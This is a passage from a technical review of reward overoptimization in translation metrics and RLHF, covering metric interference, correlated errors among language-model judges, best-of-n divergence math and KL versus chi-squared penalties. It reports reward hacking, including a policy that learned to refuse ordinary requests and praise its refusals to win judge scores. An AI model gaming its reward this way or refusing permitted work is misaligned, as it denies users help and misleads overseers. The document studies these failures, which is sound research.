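| MBR decoding with COMET | 88.4 | 82.0 | 88.0 | 72.6 | 39.8 |

COMET and chrF moved in the same direction on about 63% of segments. On about 33%, COMET rose while chrF fell. When Pombal and colleagues instead compared greedy translations from the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tower-v2, the two metrics agreed on more than 70% of segments.

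The size of the COMET gains was also misleading. On segments where chrF stayed the same, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. In a comparison without interference, a difference that large would mean people preferred the higher-scoring system about 95% of the time. MBR decoding with BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, though by less, so a closely related metric was not a safe replacement.

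As with BLEU, a fall in chrF may only reflect different wording. In the 2021 study, raters preferred the translations selected with BLEURT even though BLEU dropped from 34.3 to as low as 25.4. Pombal and colleagues therefore also compared COMET with human scores from the 2024 WMT conference. They found the same distortion for a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET to select its translations. Automatic metrics ranked this system first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not.

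Interference was weaker when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues used CometKiwi to choose 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. Training on these instead of random examples raised the system's scores on every metric, including chrF, which rose from 24.4 to 26.6.

### Correcting the inflated score

Pombal and colleagues also propose a correction, MintAdjust, that estimates what COMET would have given a translation without interference. It has three steps:

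1. Take translations from a system that didn't use COMET, and score them with COMET and four other metrics.
2. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four scores.
3. Score the COMET-optimized system's translations with the four other metrics, and replace the COMET scores with the random forest's predictions.

Suppose a translation selected with COMET scores 90 on COMET. If ordinary translations with similar scores on the other metrics average 86 on COMET, its adjusted score will be about 86.

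The test used pairs of WMT24 systems that included the COMET-optimized one. A metric scored higher if it ranked the systems as people did and with similar confidence.

| | All pairs | Pairs of strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

The correction made almost no difference across all pairs and helped slightly with the strong systems. Keeping COMET, despite its interference, would have been slightly better than replacing it with xCOMET or MetricX. A version of MintAdjust with different inputs and more training systems reached 0.866 on all pairs, but the team found it by trying several versions on the same test data.

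MintAdjust is cheap because it doesn't need human ratings, but this also means that if the other metrics overrate the same bad translation as COMET does, the random forest will predict a high score for it too.

### Shared errors among language model judges

Many RLHF studies evaluate a policy with a related reward model or a language model judge. Language model judges can interfere with evaluation just as translation metrics do. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 to select Chinese-to-English translations, the score it gave them rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while their COMET score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

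Recent evidence suggests that using a judge from a different developer helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors if they share a developer or base architecture, but also if they are more accurate.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this means for panels of judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the team calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. With *n* judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much statistical information as this number of independent judges:

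$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56, so its three judges were equivalent to about 1.4. Each was right in 91–93% of cases, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabeled pairs in the benchmark, on which accurate judges would all appear to be wrong.

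Adding the small models to a panel of six frontier judges roughly doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. But more independent judges aren't necessarily more accurate. The majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was still the most accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

The errors may come partly from the task. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of judge made correlated errors, and that the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Possible reasons include shared training data, overly literal reading, and disagreement among the human raters.

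Mahmoud and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their weak checker wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as their strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. A credit counted as wrong only if all three gold judges rejected it, so any error that even one judge shared with the checker went uncounted. The paper's figure of 65% for wrong new credits is therefore a lower bound.

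These correlations come mostly from fixed sets of answers, but optimization can make shared errors far more common. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, saw this happen in an experiment modeled on Gao and colleagues'. Their gold standard was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which labeled the training data for smaller judges that then provided the rewards for training policies.

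When the smaller judges gave a score immediately, the gold score rose and then fell, as in earlier experiments. When the judges had learned to reason from the gold model's written reasoning, the gold score kept rising, so by this measure overoptimization had disappeared.

The researchers then read more than 100 outputs from one of these policies, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that justified and praised the refusal. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this didn't help.

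A held-out judge, GPT-4.1, also failed to detect the problem. Under this judge, the same policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 is also an OpenAI model, but the benchmark used different prompts and compared answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

The policy's success with the gold judge seems to depend on how the smaller judges were trained. Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained judges without the gold model's reasoning, and the gold scores of the resulting policies fell as usual. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers barely changed, at 85.1 without the reasoning and 85.9 with it. Agreement on ordinary answers was therefore of little use in predicting whether a policy trained on a smaller judge would also fool the gold judge.

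## How much optimization is applied, and how is it measured?

The translation experiments measured optimization by the number of candidates or training rounds, while Gao and colleagues measured it by KL divergence. Comparing their results requires a measure that works for both, and each obvious choice has a problem.

| Measure | Works best for comparing | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples, *n* | Methods that select from samples | Training has no equivalent number |
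| Training steps | Runs with identical settings | The size of a step depends on the model and settings |
| KL divergence | Scorers, with one optimization method | It includes changes that don't affect the score |
| Proxy gain | Methods, with one scorer | Every scorer has its own units |

Even within one study, the number of training steps can be a misleading measure of optimization. After the same number of steps, Gao and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than their 1.2-billion-parameter one.

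Plotting gold score against KL divergence gave a clean curve for each method, but reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and its gold score began to fall at a higher divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare methods. A model can change in ways that the reward ignores, which increases the divergence without affecting either score. A small, targeted change can also alter a model's behavior a lot while adding little divergence.

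For example, suppose a model gives a certain kind of bad answer once in 100 million tries, and training raises this to once in 100 without changing the relative probabilities of its other answers. The KL divergence is only 0.13 nats, less than the 0.19 nats for best-of-2 sampling. Yet best-of-2 could at most double the rate of these bad answers, to 2 in 100 million.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses a quantity in its theory, called coverage, that distinguishes these cases. Coverage is the share of a model's outputs that are at least, say, 1,000 times more likely than under the starting model. In the example, this share is 1% after training and zero with best-of-2.

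Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger proxy-gold gap at first but reached a higher peak gold score. The proxy score can be used for this comparison because both methods optimized the same proxy. To compare different scorers, researchers can divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, but that unit depends on how varied the starting model's outputs are.

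### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on *n*. Suppose every possible output has a different score, and let an output's *u* be the probability that a random output from the starting model scores no higher. The median output has *u* = 0.5 and the best has *u* = 1. The best of *n* samples falls below a given *u* only if all *n* samples do, which has probability *u*ⁿ.

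The derivative of *u*ⁿ is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and this is the factor by which best-of-n changes the probability of an output at rank *u*. With eight samples, the top output becomes 8 times likelier and the median output 16 times less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

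The −1/*n* is the average of log *u* for the best of *n* samples. The formula does not depend on the scorer, so the divergence does not measure quality. A scorer that gave each output a fixed random number would produce the same divergence without improving quality.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) also derived a limit on the win rate, which is how often the selected output outscores a new random sample according to the same scorer. The win rate is at most *n*/(*n* + 1), because the new sample has one chance in *n* + 1 of scoring highest.

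| Samples | KL divergence (nats) | Highest win rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 89% | One round of the 2024 translation training loop |
| 20 | 2.05 | 95% | Pombal and colleagues' MBR decoding with COMET |
| 128 | 3.86 | 99.2% | Kovacs and colleagues' selection experiments |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | Close to the 1,024 samples in several MBR studies |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-n test |

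Most translation experiments fall between 1 and 6 nats. Each doubling of *n* adds at most about 0.7 nats. The win rate doesn't depend on the scorer's units, but is of little use for large *n* because it is already near its maximum at 128 samples.

### The same limit for MBR decoding

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) presents reranking and MBR decoding as two ways to rank the same set of candidates. The best-of-*n* value is an upper limit for any rule that picks one of *n* samples, including these two.

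If the starting model's outputs fall in a given set with probability *p*, the chosen output can be in that set only if at least one of the *n* samples is, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 0.1% of a system's translations are in the wrong language, any selection rule will return a wrong-language translation at most 0.8% of the time with 8 samples, 12% with 128 and 63% with 1,000.

For any *p*, best-of-n reaches this limit exactly when the set consists of the highest-scoring outputs. No other rule can concentrate more probability in a set of the same size. Since KL divergence rises as probability becomes more concentrated, the KL divergence of MBR decoding can't exceed that of best-of-n. It may be much lower, and choosing a sample at random gives a divergence of zero.

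Training has no such limit. If the system in the 2024 training loop imitated its selected translations perfectly, the second round would choose the best of eight outputs that were each the best of eight, equivalent to best-of-64. Ten rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of about a billion samples, or 19.8 nats, and twenty rounds would reach 40.6 nats. Real fine-tuning is less exact, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they help explain how a loop with eight candidates could ruin a system when a single selection from 1,024 did not.

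### Repeated outputs and restricted sampling

Beirami and colleagues proved that the best-of-n formula for KL divergence, which earlier papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It can be far too high when the same output appears more than once among the samples. If a model has only two equally likely outputs, selection can at most return the better one every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with n. For prompts with few plausible answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already too high at about 20 samples.

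Short sentences cause the same problem in translation. If the top-scoring translation of a sentence has a probability of 5%, the KL divergence can't exceed log 20, or 3.0 nats, however many samples the system draws. Ties between different translations also lower the KL divergence, because the scores don't favor one over another.

The measurement also depends on the starting distribution, because translation researchers often restrict which tokens the model can sample. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95, which limits each step to the fewest most probable tokens that cover 95% of the probability. The best-of-n formula then measures the distance from this restricted distribution. Measured from the model's full distribution, the restriction adds up to 0.05 nats per token, or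 up to 1.5 nats for a 30-token sentence, which is more than best-of-8 adds.

Greedy decoding always returns the same translation, so if the full model gives that translation a probability of 1 in 1,000, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, even without a scorer. Changing the sampling temperature can also change the divergence, but the best-of-n formula depends only on the number of samples. Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes drew 1,024 samples at each of two temperatures, so the formula gives 5.9 nats for both, although raters found more errors at the higher temperature.

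### When more selection helps

Selecting from more candidates doesn't always make translations worse. Tan and colleagues generated up to 1,024 translations per sentence with Qwen2.5 models and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. Four bilingual annotators then rated English-to-Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size from 0 to 100.

| Model parameters | One random sample | Best of 1,024 |
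|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The human reference translations scored 73.5. Tan and colleagues measured these gains against a random sample at a temperature of 1, which is often a worse translation than greedy decoding produces. Some of the improvement may come from avoiding bad samples, which greedy decoding also does, so the gains may not contradict Kovacs and colleagues' finding that selecting with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. The annotators saw only the two extremes, so quality could have peaked in between. Across the six high-resource language pairs, BLEU and chrF++ (a version of chrF) peaked at about 16 to 32 samples and then declined slightly, while the learned metrics kept rising.

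In English-to-Icelandic translation, BLEU and chrF++ scores fell significantly for every model except the largest. The smaller models often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. CometKiwi still selected these translations, and scores on the learned evaluation metrics improved steadily. More samples helped when the model could write the target language well, but otherwise they introduced more errors that CometKiwi could fail to detect.

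Tan and colleagues also compared selection against reinforcement learning that used a larger version of CometKiwi as a reward. The table shows English-to-Chinese results for 7-billion-parameter models.

| | BLEU | ReMedy | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 35.2 | 64.6 | 73.6 |
| Best of 8 | 35.8 | 66.6 | 77.0 |
| Best of 1,024 | 35.4 | 67.0 | 79.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.8 | 66.4 | 78.0 |

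Best-of-8 and reinforcement learning did about equally well on the learned metrics, but only reinforcement learning lowered BLEU. This would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning moves a model further from its starting point for the same gain. But nobody measured the KL divergence here, and the lower BLEU could partly reflect freer wording.

### When more selection harms

Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* that a larger pool of samples gives MBR decoding more opportunities to exploit a metric's quirks. Their main experiments don't test this directly, because the number of candidates stayed at 256, which limits the optimization to 4.5 nats. Only the number of sampled translations compared with each candidate varied. The table shows changes for English to German, relative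 to a baseline without MBR decoding.

| Translations compared with | BLEURT (used for selection) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.4 | +1.2 | −2.6 |
| 32 | +7.2 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| 256 | +7.4 | +2.0 | −1.4 |

More comparisons improved all three metrics, probably because averaging over 4 translations is noisier than averaging over 256. BLEURT gained far more than COMET, while BLEU fell.

Part of the gain in BLEURT also seems not to have reflected better translations. Soetedjo and colleagues arranged the BLEURT scores for all pairs of translations in a table and kept only the strongest pattern in it, treating the rest as noise. Selecting with the simplified scores lowered BLEURT by 1.0 but raised BLEU by 0.6, chrF by 0.2 and COMET by 0.1. No human rated the translations, so it isn't clear which translations people would prefer.

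There is better evidence of harm from RLHF. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites results from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for testing RLHF methods with simulated annotators. It reports that best-of-n gets worse beyond 16 samples when 25% of the preference labels are wrong. Sixteen samples is just 1.8 nats, and real annotators disagree roughly 25% of the time.

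Noise in the training labels, unlike simple random noise in the score itself, can make the gold score fall, because a reward model that learns from wrong labels may misjudge whole types of answers. In *AlpacaFarm*, win rates rose and then fell with both human labels and noisy simulated ones. With consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, win rates did not fall, and best-of-1,024 looked much better than PPO, contrary to the results with human labels.

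The size of the decline with human labels is less certain. *AlpacaFarm* reports human-rated win rates of 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, which is no real difference. Even 16 samples roughly doubled the average answer length, from 278 to 570 characters.

Sriraman and Block assume a reward model that rarely misranks pairs of ordinary outputs, and prove that best-of-n then achieves an optimal win rate if *n* is well chosen. With too many samples, best-of-n can still fail. For example, if the reward model ranks the worst 0.1% of outputs highest, it will misrank only about 0.2% of random pairs, but best-of-1,000 will return one of those outputs 63% of the time.

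### How much optimization the data can support

The best choice of *n* depends partly on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad and colleagues show that with *M* preference comparisons and a KL budget of *K* nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*.

Their model has a large collection of possible responses, each with an independent gold reward from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability *p*. The starting model knows nothing about the rewards, and the optimized model can use the results of *M* comparisons. Its average gain then satisfies

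$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives two separate limits:

1. The starting model chooses blindly, so its rewards follow the normal distribution. A standard inequality relates the averages of two distributions to their KL divergence, and here it gives gain ≤ *K*/*t* + *t*σ²/2 for any positive *t*. The best choice of *t* gives σ√(2*K*).
2. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* responses, and nothing is known about the others. About 2*pM* of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even if the model always picked the best of these, the highest of that many normal draws would average at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)) above the mean.

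To show that a model can get close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues choose about √(2*M*) responses and compare every pair. With *M* = 10,000 comparisons, they can fully rank 141 responses. The model then picks the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt, within its KL budget. For large *M* and *K*, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the limit.

If each response suits 1% of prompts, the second limit is 3.3 standard deviations with 10,000 comparisons, and raising the KL budget above 5.3 nats doesn't increase it. With a million comparisons, a hundred times as many, the limit rises by only a little more than a third, to 4.5 standard deviations, and the useful budget rises to 9.9 nats.

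The theory explains why the gain levels off, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons, so its score is correct on average even for the outputs it selects, which is not guaranteed for a trained reward model.

### The experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of *M* using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the gold reward model. This model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. They then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

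For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. Across all proxy sizes, with and without label noise, √(log *M*) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. The law also held when choosing the best sample was replaced with reweighting the samples by their proxy scores, a stand-in for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

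The evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log *M* explained 99.0% of the variance for the smallest proxy, and fitted slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Each fit used only ten values of *M*. Larger datasets also contained more prompts as well as more comparisons, so prompt variety may account for some of the gain.

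### Applying the law to translation metrics

Several assumptions behind this law don't suit translation metrics. It assumes that rewards are normally distributed and so have no maximum, but translation quality does have one. If 20% of a system's translations of a sentence are free of errors, 20 samples will include at least one error-free translation 99% of the time. After that, even a perfect scorer gains almost nothing from more samples, while a flawed scorer gets more chances to pick a bad translation. The gold rewards in Aouad and colleagues' experiment weren't quite normal either. For all four prompts they examined, the distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

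Also, changing one word of a translation often barely affects its quality, so a rating of one translation provides information about many others. The second half of the proof assumes instead that nothing is known about a response outside the training data. This assumption is unrealistic for reward models too, and every prompt in the experiment's test was new. The results therefore support the shape of the law more than its explanation.

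Most translation metrics learn from ratings, not comparisons. In the proof, *M* comparisons are enough to rank about √(2*M*) responses, whereas *M* accurate ratings would rank *M* translations. Ratings might therefore support more optimization per human judgment, although noise and differences between raters would reduce this advantage.

Even if these differences didn't matter, translation researchers couldn't use the law to find a safe number of samples, because nobody knows *p*, the fraction of ratings relevant to a given sentence. Treating CometKiwi's 657,000 ratings as comparisons gives a useful KL budget of 14.1 nats (about 3.6 million samples in best-of-n) if every rating is relevant to every sentence, and 4.9 nats (about 360 samples) if only one in 10,000 is.

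## What does a KL penalty do?

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, where β is a number that the developers choose:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

A large β keeps the model close to where it started, and a small one lets it change more to increase its reward. Developers hope that the scorer is fairly accurate on the kinds of outputs the starting model writes, so that a model that stays close to the starting model can't exploit many of the scorer's errors.

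### The model that the penalty favors

The best possible model under this objective has a simple formula. It multiplies each output's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, then divides by a constant *Z* so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why this is the best model, solve the formula for the reward, which gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

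$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the objective is highest when π = π\*. DPO's implicit reward is the same equation without the constant.

Suppose a system translates a German sign that forbids walking on a lawn. It has three possible outputs. The third adds a rule that isn't on the sign, and the metric overrates it. The numbers are hypothetical.

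| | Starting probability | Metric score | True quality | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It is forbidden to enter the lawn." | 69.9% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 45.8% | 0.2% |
| "Keep off the grass." | 30.0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 53.4% | 14.2% |
| "Keep off the grass. Dogs must be on a lead." | 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.8% | 85.6% |

At β = 0.1, the average metric score rises from 0.73 to 0.76 and the average quality from 0.73 to 0.75, with a KL divergence of 0.13 nats. At β = 0.02, the metric score reaches 0.93, but quality drops to 0.37, with a KL divergence of 5.7 nats.

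The third output scores 0.15 higher than the second, but the second starts out 300 times as likely. The formula multiplies the odds of the third output relative to the second by *e*^(0.15/β), which is only 4.5 at β = 0.1 but about 1,800 at β = 0.02, enough to overcome the difference in starting probability. The penalty suppresses the third output only because it is rare, and it would suppress an equally rare but excellent translation just as much.

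The formula also has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Gao and colleagues suggest that this might explain why a larger policy didn't overoptimize more in their experiments. If a larger model mainly provides a better prior, it needn't put more pressure on the reward model.

### The penalty as a form of early stopping

Gao and colleagues tested several penalty strengths using a policy and a proxy reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. The penalty only made the gold score settle earlier, much like stopping training at that point.

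With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same KL divergence, as the formula predicts. Among all models with a given KL divergence, π\* has the highest possible reward, so the penalty discourages changes that increase divergence without raising the reward. In this experiment, the higher proxy score only widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Even in their runs without an explicit penalty, PPO's small updates slowed the model's divergence from its starting point. The researchers don't know why this indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

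Even if the penalty works like early stopping, it is useful in practice. With a suitable β, the model settles at a safe distance from the initial model, whereas without a penalty, developers have to stop training at the right moment. But they need some measure of the gold score to choose either β or the stopping point, and if the penalty is too weak, the model can settle past the point where that score peaks.

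### When the scorer's errors have heavy tails

Keeping the KL divergence small is not enough for some kinds of error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy reward as true quality plus an error, and shows that the outcome depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

In a light-tailed distribution such as the normal, the probability of an extreme value shrinks at least exponentially as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly, so very large values are rare but not negligible. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, another model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model.

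The proof works by moving a little probability to outputs with extreme rewards. Suppose the chance of a reward above *t* is 1/*t*³ for any *t* above 1. Each row of this table shows a different model that raises the average reward by about 15. The last column shows chi-squared divergence, another measure of distance, which the next part explains.

| Model favors rewards above | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
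|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10 million |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

The KL divergence shrinks from row to row because the model changes a smaller share of its outputs, but the rewards for those outputs grow. With a normally distributed reward, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average reward by at most 0.55 standard deviations.

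A model in the last row would write almost exactly what it wrote before, so if true quality is light-tailed, average quality barely changes no matter how high the proxy reward gets. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. In their theorem, quality ends up no better than the starting model's, though not necessarily worse.

A penalized training run wouldn't necessarily find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case quality might improve too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the KL divergence near a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. They expect that a model trained this way could gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

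The theory is more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If they are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit. This extends the result for plain noise, where the gold score keeps rising with the proxy.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. They used one of them, Starling 7B, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. The evidence was less clear for random strings of tokens. They also searched for the strings that Starling would score highest. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence, but this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Their search covered a tiny fraction of all possible strings, so it can't rule out heavy tails.

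If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think the more likely cause is that errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right except for outputs within one standard deviation of average, where it makes large random errors. These errors average zero and have light tails, yet the highest-scoring outputs are mostly mediocre ones with large positive errors. As selection gets stricter, the average quality of the selected outputs approaches one standard deviation above average by direct calculation, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, but it still can't grow without limit.

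A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure. A bound would do harm in some tasks, such as trading, where a system would be penalized no more for a very large loss than for one that just reaches the bound. It does little harm in translation because quality has a natural maximum, and scores from metrics such as MetricX already have a fixed range.

But bounded scores don't prevent ordinary exploitation. LLaMAX3 was trained with a MetricX reward and a KL penalty, and it still learned to write in the wrong language. A rise in wrong-language output from 7.7% to 92.4% can take as little as 2.1 nats of KL divergence, about the same as best-of-20 sampling. If the starting rate had been 0.1%, it would have taken at least 6.1 nats. A KL penalty therefore does little to prevent errors that the starting model already makes fairly often.

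### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared divergence is more sensitive to outputs that have become much more likely. For each output, take the ratio of its new probability to its old one, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over the starting model's outputs:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi_0(y) \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence grows from row to row while the KL divergence shrinks. The reward can rise by at most its standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. Limiting the chi-squared divergence therefore rules out this failure as long as the standard deviation is finite.

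Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make a more general argument. Developers can train a scorer to be accurate on the starting model's outputs, but they need it to be accurate on the optimized model's. If ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the starting model's outputs, then its average error on the new model's outputs is at most

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

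The lawn example reaches this limit almost exactly. The metric is wrong only about the rare third output, so ε is just 0.02. At β = 0.02, 1 + χ² is about 730, which makes the limit 0.56. The actual error is also 0.56, the difference between the average metric score of 0.93 and the average quality of 0.37.

Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. If rewards range from 0 to *R*, a KL penalty alone lets training multiply an output's probability by up to about *e*^(*R*/β). The combined penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + *R*/β. In the lawn example at β = 0.02, the combined penalty gives the three outputs probabilities of 16%, 83% and 0.9%, for an average quality of 0.78. With a KL penalty alone, no value of β raises the average quality above 0.76.

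The advantage can grow with the amount of data. Huang and colleagues consider a starting model that gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It also gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2*n*), where *n* is the number of human comparisons. One rare answer is worth 1 and the other 0, but they are so rare that the data may well include neither, in which case the reward model may confuse them.

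With only a KL penalty, the worthless answer becomes as likely as the safe one when β falls to 1/(2 log *n*), where *n* is the number of comparisons. This threshold is 0.072 for a thousand comparisons and 0.036 for a million. With the combined penalty, β can be proportional to 1/√*n*, which shrinks by a factor of about 32 over the same range. The model can then make much better use of the additional data without favoring the worthless answer.

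Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar recommendation from a different assumption. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation *r* on the starting model's outputs. On other outputs, the two can differ by any amount. Measuring both gains in standard deviations, they prove that

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

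With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 1, the true gain is at least 0.33 if the chi-squared divergence is 1. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −1, so the model could be worse than at the start.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider this guarantee weak. They instead calculate the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. This gives a tighter bound:

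$$\text{true gain} \ge r \times \text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2}$$

In the same example with a divergence of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.33 to 0.6. But both bounds become positive at the same divergence, about 1.56 here, so the new bound guarantees larger gains without extending the range in which a gain is certain. In five test environments, policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

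Laidlaw and colleagues also tested both penalties in RLHF, using a large reward model as the gold reward and a smaller one as the proxy. For each penalty, they tried a range of strengths and reported results for the one with the best gold score. The figures are medians and standard deviations over five runs.

| | Gold score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
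| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Each penalty turned a large loss into a small gain. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, because stopping the unpenalized run early might have worked just as well. The chi-squared penalty gave more consistent results than the KL penalty, but its advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The theory supports chi-squared penalties more strongly than this experiment does.

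Laidlaw and colleagues also propose a second change, which is to penalize differences in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. In a diabetes simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked close to the starting policy, but its patients' glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. This change matters less for translation because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent when a model writes one translation or answer and then stops. They could differ for agents that take many steps.

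### How translation researchers restrain their models

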